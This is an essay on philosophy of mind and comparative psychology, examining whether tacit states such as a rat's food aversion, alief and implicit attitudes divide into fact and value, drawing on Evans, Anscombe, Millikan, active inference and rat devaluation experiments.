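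Evans's solution was to look for the causes of her understanding. She tacitly knows the shorter theory if, for each word, a single state helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences containing it. One could find evidence of such states in how she learns and forgets. Suppose she hears a new name in just two sentences and can then understand it with all the other predicates she knows. This would be inexplicable if she had to learn each sentence separately. It would also be evidence of a single state if she forgot one sentence with a certain name and forgot the other nine along with it.

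A tacit state of this sort can operate in many situations, but Evans denied that it is a belief. He explained why by comparing a rat that avoids a food that made it ill with a man who believes that a food is poisonous. The two states are alike in some ways. The rat's state arose from an experience that could have given a person the belief, and it leads to something that a person with the belief might do. But the rat can express its state only by not eating the food. The man can also keep someone else from eating the food, give it to an enemy or use it to kill himself. If he believes that small doses of a poison make people immune to it, he might even eat a little every day.

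Evans concluded that a belief has to be "at the service of many distinct projects", and that what it contributes to each must depend on the person's other beliefs. Having such a belief requires concepts. To believe that one food is poisonous, a person must be able to think of another food as poisonous. A speaker's tacit knowledge of meaning is not a belief by this standard, because she can use it only to speak and understand her language.

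Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, accepted this argument and extended the example of the rat. If the rat moved the food to an aggressor's feeding place, kept its young away from the food and slipped some into an experimenter's tea, there would be reason to attribute beliefs and desires to it. The actual rat does none of this, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and that it now avoids it.

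Evans's argument about which states are beliefs also has a consequence for the distinction between fact and value. The man's belief makes the same contribution whether he wants to protect a friend or harm an enemy, so one can separate what he takes to be the case from what he wants. With the rat, one could say that it believes the food is harmful and wants to avoid harm, or that it has simply come to dislike the taste, and nothing it does would favour one description over the other. If this is right, a state is purely factual only if the agent can combine it with different aims, and a state that serves a single purpose cannot be separated into a factual part and an evaluative part.

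The same reasoning applies to valuing, which must be able to combine with different beliefs. Wright considered whether intentions might be easier to attribute than beliefs, since a person seems to express the intention to avoid a food just by avoiding it. But people also express an intention when they try and fail to carry it out, and when they do whatever they think will help. Someone who intends to avoid peanuts may read a label, question a waiter or refuse a harmless biscuit by mistake. Her aim stays the same, but what she does depends on her beliefs. A rat that could only turn away from one smell would have neither a belief nor an aim of this kind.

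Evans's comparison suggests that the rat's state differs from that of a rubber band, which also has only one response but contains neither fact nor value. The rat acquired its aversion from an experience that is evidence of harm, and the aversion steers it away from that harm. The state therefore resembles a belief in its origin and a desire in its effect, even though nothing in the rat allows the two to be separated. This is a reason to treat the state as an undivided mixture of fact and value rather than as containing neither. By the same standard, a tendency that a chess program learned from its wins and losses is a better candidate for containing either than an instruction that a programmer wrote into it.

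### Narrow beliefs and neutral mechanisms

Some ordinary beliefs also have few uses. John Campbell raised this objection with the example of someone who knows the plot structure of *Bleak House*. Wright replied that what matters is whether the knowledge would lead to different behaviour if the person's other beliefs and desires were different. The reader could recount the plot to a friend, or lie about it to spoil a rival's exam. Even if she never does either, her knowledge does not commit her to any particular aim.

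Beliefs can also be isolated from one another. David Lewis admitted in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He evidently never used all three beliefs at once, but he could have used his belief about the street to walk home, to direct a visitor or to send someone the wrong way. Because these isolated beliefs were not tied to one aim, they do not count against the claim that fact and value are undivided in a state that serves only one purpose.

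Depth perception is a harder case for the claim. The state that measures the difference between the two retinal images is extremely specialized, but it doesn't seem evaluative. It produces beliefs about which things are closer, and people can use these beliefs to thread a needle or throw a punch. Evans's speaker is a similar case. Wright asked what desire could explain why she uses her tacit knowledge of meaning to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and could not think of one. Her tacit knowledge serves only this one process, but through it she learns what other people have said, and she can use that for any purpose.

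In some cases, isolation even helps keep values out. Fodor (1985), in *Précis of The Modularity of Mind*, points out that in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer learns that they are equal, however much she wants the illusion to disappear. Much of perception is therefore insensitive to both beliefs and desires. He writes, "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." Fodor contrasts perception with chess, where a player's moves depend on whether she is trying to win, trying to lose or just fooling around.

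Fodor's example of a reflex is closer to the rat. If a friend jabs a finger towards someone's eye, the person blinks, however certain she is that the friend would never hurt her. The reflex goes straight from an approaching object to a protective movement, without producing a belief that she could use in some other way. So the number of processes that can use a state matters less than how the state leads to action. Fact and value remain undivided when a state's only route to action has an aim built into it, but they can be separate, even for a very specialized state, if the route passes through beliefs that can serve other aims.

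Evans's view that knowledge of meaning is isolated is also disputed. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of the facts and principles of meaning, and that this knowledge is part of what makes them competent. Writing puns and advertising slogans seems to draw on such knowledge for purposes other than understanding what someone has said. If Waights Hickman is right, Evans's speaker is more like the man than the rat, but the speaker's knowledge is equally factual on either view.

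### Differences of degree

There is no obvious number of aims that a state must serve before it counts as a belief. A rat that avoided a food and also kept its young away from it would be a little more like the man, and Wright's poisoner would be even more like him. Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated, and allows that states can represent a fact to varying degrees, depending on how closely they resemble the belief in it. The separation of fact from value would then also come in degrees. It can still be useful without a sharp boundary, as the words "bald" and "tall" are.

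Real rats may also be more capable than the rat in Evans's example. Savanah's *Can Rats Reason?* notes that researchers have claimed since at least the mid-1980s that rats can make inferences, plan for the future and have something like propositional knowledge. Experimenters can test part of this by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the rat still works for it. If rats do combine what they have learned with changing aims, Evans's distinction would still hold, but rats would be the wrong example of it.

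Availability also depends on the rest of the mind. A chess program may have only one aim, but a player trying to lose could use the same representation of the board. Almost any state, including the one behind the rat's aversion, could serve a second aim if someone rewired enough of the system around it. Evans avoids this problem by asking what the state does in the agent's existing system. But it is often unclear how much an engineer can change before she has built a new system, as with the two ways of making a chess program lose.

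### A password one can type but not say

In 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written about how minds are organized, used the idea of availability to define explicitness. On this definition, an element of a mind is explicit to the extent that it is ready to be related to other elements when that would be suitable. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, someone makes up a computer password, learns to type it without thinking and then mostly forgets how to say it. She now types it faster, but her knowledge of it has become less explicit. She would find it hard to say the password over the telephone or check whether it contains two vowels.

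Benson-Tilsen and Evans both look at what else in a mind can use a state, and neither relies on whether the person can put it into words. But Evans thought the contrast between the rat and the man pointed to fundamentally different mechanisms, and that belief requires concepts and a network of other beliefs. Benson-Tilsen sets no such threshold, and treats what people call "implicit understanding" as understanding that is explicit in some ways and not in others. Someone who can recite a formula from advanced mathematics and define every term in it, but can't do much with it, also has understanding of this kind. Putting an element into words can make it more explicit by connecting it to others, as can drawing a picture or building an index.

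Benson-Tilsen's examples also include genes. If one gene affects two traits, a mutation that improves one of them may damage the other. Evolution can reduce this conflict by dividing the work between two genes, each of which can then change separately. Programmers similarly split up code that handles two tasks. These cases suggest that to divide the rat's aversion into fact and value, the rat would need to be able to use its information about the food without shunning it, and to protect its health in ways unrelated to this food.

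But a state can be far from explicit without mixing fact and value. A typist who cannot say her password can still type it to pay a bill, read a colleague's messages or show a friend what it is. Her knowledge is available to few other parts of her mind, but it is neutral between these aims. The same may be true of a cook who can tell that a butter sauce is about to split but cannot describe the cue. If she can warn an apprentice just before his sauce splits, or let one split on purpose to show him what happens, her knowledge of the sauce is separate from what she wants for it. If she could only ever move her own pan off the heat, we could not distinguish her knowledge of the sauce from her concern for it.

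## Direction of fit and states that both describe and motivate

The psychological form of the fact–value distinction separates beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. That idea comes from an example about two written lists, and it is not obvious how to apply it to someone who has no list.

### The shopper and the detective

In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective's list is wrong, and he should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, not in his list, so changing the word on the list would not fix it. The two lists can be identical, so the difference between them lies in where the mistake is when a list doesn't match what the man bought.

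Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, replaced this talk of mistakes with a claim about how mental states tend to behave. Let *p* be a proposition, such as that there is butter in the basket. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive the same perception and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. So a shopper who believes there is butter in his basket will stop believing it when he sees margarine there instead, but if he wants butter, he will go back to the shelf. Smith used this account to argue that belief alone never motivates anyone, because being motivated involves having a goal, and having a goal is a state that the world has to fit.

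Both accounts depend on a shared content. Anscombe's lists have the word "butter" on them, and Smith's definitions mention *p* throughout. Without the proposition, nothing determines which perceptions count against a state, but states can still differ in how they respond to failure. If a cook's sauce splits although she moved the pan at the usual moment, one state may change so that she moves it earlier next time, while another stays the same and keeps her trying for a smooth sauce. Some scientists already apply this distinction to states that nobody puts into words. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* counts patterns of activity in sensory systems as possible belief-like states, which track what is probable, and contrasts them with desire-like states, which track what is valuable to the agent.

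This reduced test can be hard to use. Suppose after several failures the cook begins to leave the pan on longer and serves a grainier sauce. Her sense of timing may have drifted, or she may have lowered her standard. An observer would need more evidence to tell which, such as whether she still sends back a grainy sauce in a restaurant.

### Problems with the test

The test faces counterexamples even when the propositions are clear. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives the example of the puddles that seem to lie on a hot road. An experienced driver perceives the road as wet, but this does not weaken her belief that it is dry. No appearance could shake most people's belief that 2 + 2 = 4, either. Some desires also fail the test. Sue supports an American football team, the 49ers, but switches to another team whenever they start losing. She really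 does want the 49ers to win while she supports them, but her desire fades when Smith's account says it should persist.

The definition of belief becomes circular if it says that a belief fades only when the person takes the contrary perception to be accurate, or at least to be evidence, because taking a perception to be accurate is itself a belief. Defining a belief as whatever gives way to a state with the opposite content would also count some intentions as beliefs. An intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to visit, and an intention is not obviously a belief. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be only a metaphor, although they allow that beliefs and desires might still differ in a broader range of roles.

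The circularity might not matter to someone who already knows roughly what a belief is and only wants to sort beliefs from desires. It is a more serious problem for tacit states. To test whether the cook's sense of the sauce is anything like a belief, we would first have to know which of her other states are beliefs.

Another option is to return to Anscombe's talk of mistakes and say that beliefs ought to give way to contrary facts, whether or not they do. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends an account of this kind. Sobel and Copp think such accounts get the explanation backwards. In their view, beliefs ought to track the world because they are the sort of state that can track it, much as murder is wrong because of what it involves. A normative account would also use an "ought" to distinguish belief from desire, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use that distinction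 to separate fact from value.

In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer objects that the usual account mixes up two properties. Someone who assumes something for the sake of argument, or fantasizes about it, need not change her mind when it turns out to be false. Yet, like a believer, she represents it as being so rather than as something to bring about. Archer therefore identifies direction of fit with the inferences that an attitude supports. The premises "the office door is shut" and "if the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away" imply that Professor Smith is away. If the first premise is instead the command "Shut the office door!", nothing follows about Professor Smith. On this view, belief-like attitudes work like statements in reasoning, and desire-like attitudes work like commands. This account handles assumptions well, but it does not apply to a knack that cannot serve as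 a premise.

Skilled action raises a different problem. In *Refitting the Mirrors*, Miracchi and Carter conclude that mental states and actions do not divide into two kinds with opposite directions of fit. They point out that Anscombe placed the mistake in the shopper's performance only "if this and this alone constitutes a mistake". He might also be at fault for having that list, if it includes something he shouldn't buy or can't get. Many actions also succeed by adapting to the world. In ballroom dancing, the follower aims to move in harmony with the leader, so she fails by her own standard if she ignores what he is doing. The leader also dances badly if he is insensitive to what his partner can do. An improvising musician aims to get something general right, such as the rhythmic flow, rather than to produce particular notes.

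Their examples show that a skill as a whole has to both fit the world and change it. But one can still find both roles in the follower's dancing. Her aim of moving with the leader stays the same throughout, while her sense of where he is going changes with each step.

### How a disposition could be mistaken

Direction of fit requires the possibility of mismatch, which a bare disposition does not provide. If a certain salt failed to dissolve in water, chemists would revise their description of it instead of accusing it of an error. Saul Kripke made this point central to his reading of Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she previously meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below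 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with what she meant, and none of her past answers show that the sceptic is wrong.

Kripke argues that her disposition to answer 125 can't be what made her mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone may regularly forget to carry a digit when adding long numbers. If she means whatever function fits her dispositions, she is correctly calculating something other than the sum, rather than adding badly. Counting only the answers she would give under ideal conditions assumes that she means addition, if ideal conditions are those in which she would give the correct sum.

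The same problem arises for skills. Suppose the cook moves the pan a few seconds late whenever she is tired. If her skill is just her tendency to act in certain ways, then moving the pan at that moment when tired is part of the skill, and she isn't late. Ryle added that skilled people are ready to correct their lapses. But this readiness is another disposition, and the cook could be disposed to "correct" good timing into bad. Similarly, someone who has moved house may keep reaching for the light switch where it was in her old house. This is a mistake only relative to her aim of turning on the light, because the habit is working as it always has.

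An agent's aims can therefore supply a standard, as when "too late" for the cook means too late for a smooth sauce. But then we have to know what she values before we can say what she knows. A standard from outside the agent would avoid this difficulty, but it might have no connection to her values. Heal, in *Mind and Value*, distinguishes standards that someone can acknowledge with indifference from those that concern what matters to her. For instance, a mourner may agree that people ought to wear dark clothes to funerals but not care whether they do.

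### Functions and the hen's call

Ruth Millikan takes the standard from biology. On her theory, a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why things of its type have continued to be reproduced. A thing can therefore fail to perform its function, even most of the time. The eyeblink reflex, for example, goes off uselessly far more often than it keeps anything out of the eye, but keeping things out is still its function because that explains why animals have the reflex.

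Millikan applied this idea to Kripke's problem in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly that sees a possible mate turns by an amount that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Many rules, including ones like "quus", fit all the turns his ancestors made. But his nervous system is supposed to conform only to the rule that explains how those turns led to mating. A fly that departs from this rule makes a kind of error, even though flies do not represent the rule.

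States that have never existed before can also have functions. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) gives the example of a chameleon whose skin matches its surroundings. The exact colour pattern may be new, but it has the function of hiding the chameleon because the mechanism that produced it works by matching. A skill or belief acquired last week can likewise get its function from the learning mechanisms that produced it.

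Millikan uses functions to define two kinds of representation. A *directive* representation, such as a desire or a blueprint, has the function of guiding whatever uses it in producing the situation it represents. A *descriptive* representation represents a condition that must hold for its users to perform their own functions in the normal way. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet normally helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

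Some representations are both descriptive and directive. Millikan named them "pushmi-pullyu representations" after a two-headed animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* stories. For example, when a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The function of the call is to get them to come and eat, so it is directive. It succeeds in feeding them only if there is food where she is calling, so it is also descriptive. Millikan assumes that the call brings the chicks directly, without their forming a belief about the food, consulting a desire to eat or working out what to do.

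A pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a belief joined to a desire. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, and a pure goal only if it can combine it with information. The chicks don't need to be able to do either. Evans's rat, which can use what it has learned about a food only to avoid it, seems to be in a similar state. On Millikan's theory, the rat has got something wrong if the food was harmless, because its aversion then doesn't protect it from anything.

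Millikan thinks human beings also have such states. A person who grasps that "we don't eat peas with our fingers" may be learning what people do and what to do in a single thought. Intentions may be another case. Someone's intention to spend Friday in Rome guides her towards going there, and when she plans the rest of her week, she can also use it to predict where she will be on Friday. Millikan suggests that it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same information twice.

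There is a quick argument against states of this second sort. If a shopping list includes bananas and the basket has none, changing either one fixes the mismatch. But *Against representations with two directions of fit* points out that if both have to change, the list ends up without bananas and the basket with them, which is another mismatch. The hen's call escapes this argument because it has two different contents, that there is food here and that the chicks are to come. Huw Price had already noted in 1989 that Smith's account rules out only a state that is both a belief and a desire with the same content. Intentions are a harder case because Millikan thinks their two contents coincide. But Millikan does not define the two roles by what has to change after a failure. If the traveller misses her flight, her intention has failed both as a guide and as a prediction, but it does not follow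 that she must correct both failures at once.

A more general objection is that Millikan's theory implies that pushmi-pullyu states are everywhere. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* argues that, on this theory, every representation has a user whose function is to produce some effect. If a representation is directive whenever it is supposed to make its user produce an effect, every representation is directive, including the belief about the umbrella. Millikan has replied that this is a misunderstanding of her theory. The umbrella example suggests one way to resist the conclusion. Depending on what its owner wants, the belief might lead her to fetch the umbrella, infer that a friend has returned it or tell someone else where to look. It can help produce any of these effects, but it does not direct her towards any one of them.

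We cannot infer what an agent values from biological functions. When someone tries to put in a contact lens and her eyelid shuts, the reflex is performing its function, but she wishes it would stop. So we can use biological function to explain how a tacit state could go wrong, but not to show that the agent cares whether it does.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that researchers also use to build artificial agents. It describes wanting in terms of expecting. An agent has a model that assigns probabilities to its possible observations. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it observes, and acts to bring about the observations that it "expects" in a special sense. *Active inference* (2019) explains that these expectations replace the reward function of other approaches. The more an agent prefers an outcome *o*, the higher the probability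 *P*(*o*) it assigns to that outcome in advance. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is roughly:

*G* = −(average of ln *P*(*o*) over the outcomes the plan is likely to have) − (information the plan is likely to provide)

Suppose a simulated rat in a maze has a prior preference of 0.9 for cheese and 0.1 for an electric shock. Since ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 is about 2.2, the rat will act as if cheese were worth 2.2 more units of reward than a shock, apart from any interest it has in gathering information. It can do so without thinking cheese is likely, and may even have excellent evidence that every path leads to a shock. *Active inference* calls the contrast between prior preferences and reward "in one sense" false, since one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the reverse.

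Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, keep the two roles separate. The agent's beliefs are probabilities for the hidden state of the world, which it updates as observations come in, while its desires are prior preferences over observations. It can represent that it is in one situation while preferring another. Anyone inspecting the agent can see which numbers are its beliefs and which are its preferences, even if it has no sentences for either. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers have largely overlooked how to choose these preferences, and often take them from the rewards a task already provides.

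Other versions of the theory use the same predictions for both jobs. If the brain gives a prediction more weight than sensory evidence, it moves the body to make the prediction true. If it gives the evidence more weight, it revises the prediction. Direction of fit would then depend on the weighting at a given moment. *Active inference and speech motor control* explains why this is a problem for speech. To move her tongue to a new position, a speaker has to keep track of where it is while holding the target fixed. A single prediction cannot do both, because the weighting that protects the target from revision also prevents the senses from correcting her estimate of her tongue's position.

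One response is to give some predictions priority over others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the ones with priority "first priors". But a prediction that resists contrary evidence and drives action behaves like a desire by Michael Smith's test, so the theory still distinguishes beliefs from desires, even if it calls both predictions. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire. They argue that the theory can still be consistent with explaining action by beliefs and desires.

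Learning can blur the roles again. Active inference agents can learn their preferences from experience, and an agent that came to prefer whatever it usually observed would be like Sue with her football team. After enough shocks, it would stop trying to avoid them. Its preferences would guide its actions, as desires do, but would also change to fit the evidence, as beliefs do.

### Alief

People also have quick reactions that seem to both describe and motivate. The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway that juts out over the canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many tremble and cling to the rail. Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) introduced the word "alief" for the state behind such reactions. An alief has three parts that automatically trigger one another: a representation of the situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the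 Skywalk, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to get off.

Gendler also discusses an experiment that Paul Rozin and colleagues published in 1986. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then put the labels on themselves, one reading "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". They knew both bottles contained sugar but were still reluctant to eat from the one labeled cyanide. Their reluctance is hard to explain as a belief that the sugar was poisoned, since they would have denied believing this and presumably would not have sought medical help after eating it.

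Critics have replied that an alief is just a bundle of familiar states. Greg Currie and Anna Ichino argued in *Aliefs Don't Exist, Though Some of Their Relatives Do* (2012) that representations, feelings and tendencies to act can explain these cases without a new kind of state that contains all three. The parts do seem separable. A guide who works on the Skywalk every day may see the same drop without fear, and a terrified visitor may freeze instead of leaving. Gendler's case for a single state depends on how reliably the parts occur together.

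If the critics are right, the visitor's perception of the drop belongs on the side of fact, and her fear and urge to leave on the side of value. Her alief may instead be undivided, like the hen's call, if Gendler is right. The critics' view seems more plausible here, because the visitor can also use what she sees to judge the depth of the canyon or choose where to point her camera. But some automatic reactions may have no part that the person can use separately.

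Eric Mandelbaum raised a different difficulty in *Against Alief* (2013). If the contents of an alief are merely associated with one another, it is hard to see how they could explain everything Gendler wants them to. If they have the structure of a proposition, an alief looks like an ordinary belief that conflicts with the person's other beliefs.

### Whether automatic likings respond to reasons

Psychologists have tested a version of this dilemma on "implicit attitudes", the likes and dislikes people show without being asked for their opinion. In the Implicit Association Test, participants use the same two keys to sort both names or pictures and pleasant or unpleasant words. They are usually faster when something they like shares a key with the pleasant words. In the affect misattribution procedure, participants briefly see a face, then an unfamiliar Chinese character, and judge whether the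 character is pleasant. A face they like tends to make the character seem more pleasant, even though the experimenter tells them to ignore the face.

The traditional explanation of automatic evaluations is that they are associations. Thinking of a person brings a good or bad feeling to mind, much as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, and the link is neither true nor false. Jan De Houwer argued in *A Propositional Model of Implicit Evaluation* (2014) that automatic evaluations instead depend on propositions, which can specify how two things are related. A simple association between oneself and goodness would be the same for "I am good" and "I want to be good", so it could not distinguish a description of oneself from a wish.

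Mandelbaum also defended a propositional view of implicit attitudes in *Attitude, Inference, Association* (2016). If implicit attitudes were associations, they would change only through repeatedly pairing two things or repeatedly presenting one without the other, and a good argument would have no effect. Mandelbaum cites experiments by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues in which participants learned that someone they disliked also disliked a second person. On the associative view, the two negative associations should make the second person less likeable. But participants tended to like that person more, even on an indirect measure, as if they had reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend.

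Neil Levy took a middle position in *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2015). He agreed that implicit attitudes have propositional structure and respond to some evidence, but held that they do so too patchily to count as beliefs, and called them "patchy endorsements". If so, they resemble Stich's subdoxastic states because they have only limited connections to the rest of a person's reasoning, but their contents could still be true or false.

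In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson tested how quickly such attitudes can change. Participants read that a man called Francis West had broken into and damaged his neighbours' houses and carried off precious things. They came to dislike him, both on indirect measures and in what they said. Then they learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. Across seven experiments, their automatic evaluations reversed, and they now favoured him. The reversal was still present three days later.

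In the experiments, evaluations of West reversed only when good news about him led participants to reinterpret what he had done in the houses, and not when a second task took up too much of their attention. So the reversal probably did not come just from associating West with something pleasant. Participants had to think about the new information, which suggests that a liking can be automatic once someone has it even if it did not form automatically.

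In *Sensitivity of Implicit Evaluations to Accurate and Erroneous Propositional Inferences* (2021), Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham tested more directly for logical structure, with 3,928 participants. They presented conditional statements, for example that an unfamiliar person was sincere if a blue square appeared, and then showed either the blue square or another shape. From the blue square, participants could validly infer that the person was sincere. Nothing followed from another shape, but some participants wrongly inferred that the person was not sincere. Participants' automatic evaluations were sensitive to their inferences, including the mistaken ones. The mere pairing of a name with the word "sincere" does not explain this, since the pairing was there whichever shape appeared.

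Pairings still matter, however. *How Do Explicit and Implicit Evaluations Shift?* (Kurdi, Morehouse and Dunham, 2023) combined 660 results from 51 reports, with 23,255 participants, to compare the effect of telling people how two things were related with the effect of merely presenting the things together. When the two conflicted, information about the relation usually had the larger effect, but its advantage was much greater for what people said (0.97 standard deviations) than for indirect measures (0.27). The results for indirect measures also varied widely between studies. Implicit attitudes therefore seem to reflect both propositions and associations, which is closer to Levy's view than to either of the simpler views.

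The strength of this evidence depends on the measure used. In the 2023 analysis, the affect misattribution procedure was more sensitive to information about relations than the other indirect measures. But Sean Hughes, Jamie Cummins and Ian Hussey reported that year that the procedure's effects are much stronger when participants are aware that the first picture is influencing them. If so, some of these apparently automatic likings may be closer to opinions that participants knew they were expressing.

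A liking for an invented stranger is also easier to change than one held for years. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine ways of reducing implicit racial preferences on 6,321 people. All nine worked immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. Long-standing attitudes may be more associative than new ones, or more beliefs may support them.

Even the reversal about Francis West does not show that valuing is a kind of factual belief. The new statement changed what participants thought he had done. They presumably cared about children's lives before they read it, and someone who did not care would have had little reason to start liking him. So the automatic liking depended on both a fact they had just learned and a concern they already had. To test whether the concern also has propositional structure, an experimenter would have to change it by argument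 without changing what participants believe about the facts.

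## Experiments that separate knowledge from value in habits and in amnesia

An experimenter can change what a rat knows about the result of an action, or how much it wants that result, and see whether the rat still performs the action. The method doesn't require language, so it is also suited to studying human habits that people have never put into words.

### Pressing a lever for food that has caused illness

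Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard version of this test in 1981. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some of the pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few repetitions, it stops eating them. Psychologists say that the food has lost its value, and call this stage "devaluation".
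3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer produces anything, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) describe a control group of rats that gets the same food and the same illness, but at separate times, so the rats have no reason to connect the two. The experimenter also offers free pellets, with no lever present, to confirm that the illness has put the first group off them.

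The last stage happens without food so that the rat never experiences pressing followed by pellets it dislikes. If the lever still produced pellets, the rat could press it, find the pellet disgusting and press less afterwards, which would show only that unpleasant results discourage an action. If the rat presses less even without pellets, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that the pellets are nasty.

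Adams and Dickinson found that rats with the aversion pressed less than the control rats. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another version, in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then has as much as it wants of one of them. Afterwards it does less of the action that used to produce that food. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

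The real rat does a little more than Evans's, which could only refuse the food. The dislike the real rat acquired while eating also affects a different action, which it had learned earlier. Its knowledge of the lever also seems to be separate from its appetite for the pellets, since the experimenter can remove the appetite without teaching it anything new about the lever.

Longer training changes the result. In 1982, Adams reported that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies that repeated this finding. The rats with more training had also learned to dislike the pellets, but they kept working for food they would leave uneaten.

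### Removing the link between the action and the food

A companion test leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes the action pointless. After the rat has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter starts delivering them whether it presses or not. One can measure the link between pressing and food as

Δ*P* = *P*(food, given a press) − *P*(food, given no press).

In contingency degradation, the experimenter lowers Δ*P*, the probability of a pellet with a press minus the probability without one. Suppose 60% of presses produce a pellet and no pellets arrive otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.6. If pellets then become just as likely without a press, Δ*P* falls to 0, and a rat that tracks what its pressing achieves should press less. The experimenter can also make Δ*P* negative, so that the rat gets more food by leaving the lever alone.

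Extensive training may also make rats insensitive to this change, but the evidence is mixed, according to Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They also report that damage to certain parts of a rat's brain can make it insensitive to contingency degradation while it still responds normally to devaluation. So the two tests measure different kinds of flexibility. A rat might lose the ability to notice that an action no longer produces a food but still care about the food.

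### Whether passing both tests shows belief and desire

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using the two tests to decide when an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire. The action has to depend on both a belief that it brings about a certain result and a desire for that result. Contingency degradation tests for the belief, and devaluation tests for the desire. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain that they wanted a strict standard because people readily see purposes even in sunflowers turning towards the light. A serious theory of animal minds therefore has to specify when such explanations are wrong.

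The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing, one can always save the claim that it has beliefs and desires by revising some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave an example of how an experimenter could go wrong. Switching rats from hunger to thirst changed how much they worked for sugar solution only if they had already had a chance to consume both it and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this, and who expected thirsty rats to want the solution more than hungry rats do, might conclude that the rats' pressing had nothing to do with desire, when the rats had not yet learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty animal.

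Allen and Bekoff also defended animals that persist in an action after it has become counterproductive. In one experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl when moving away would have served them better. Approaching still got them food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. They then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, which made the pigeon start pecking again. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. A belief that pecking brings food cannot explain this pattern, because the pigeon resumed pecking after getting food by not pecking.

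A further objection was that beliefs and desires may affect behaviour in ways that these tests miss. For example, a predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state means something to the animal itself unless it can guide behaviour that makes sense given its content. Useful behaviour is not enough, because evolution can produce it in an animal that does no reasoning. They concluded that experimenters have to put animals in situations where the usual arrangements no longer hold.

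This is a good argument for unnatural experiments, but it supports using the tests as evidence more than as a definition. Passing both is strong evidence that an action depends on something like a belief and, separately, on something like a desire. Failing them shows only that the particular action does not depend on both in those conditions. The overtrained rat fails when tested with its lever but still refuses the pellets, so it still dislikes them. The tests are also less demanding than Evans's standard, which required that a belief serve many projects, because a rat could pass both with one lever and one kind of food.

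### What is left in a habit

A rat's lever pressing fails both tests if it continues unchanged when pressing no longer affects whether food arrives and when the food disgusts the rat. Pressing based on a belief that it produces food should have declined in the first case, and pressing based on a desire for the food should have declined in the second. So there seems to be no knowledge about the lever that the rat could put to another use, and no desire for food that could lead it to try something else. On the traditional account, only a link between the sight of the lever and the movement remains, and the result of the movement plays no part in it.

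Someone could reply that the rat's habit contains both a belief about the lever that no evidence can change and a desire for the pellets that no sickness can remove. This would predict the same presses, but it is hard to see what would make it true. A belief and a desire that never vary separately explain the rat's behaviour no better than a single link would.

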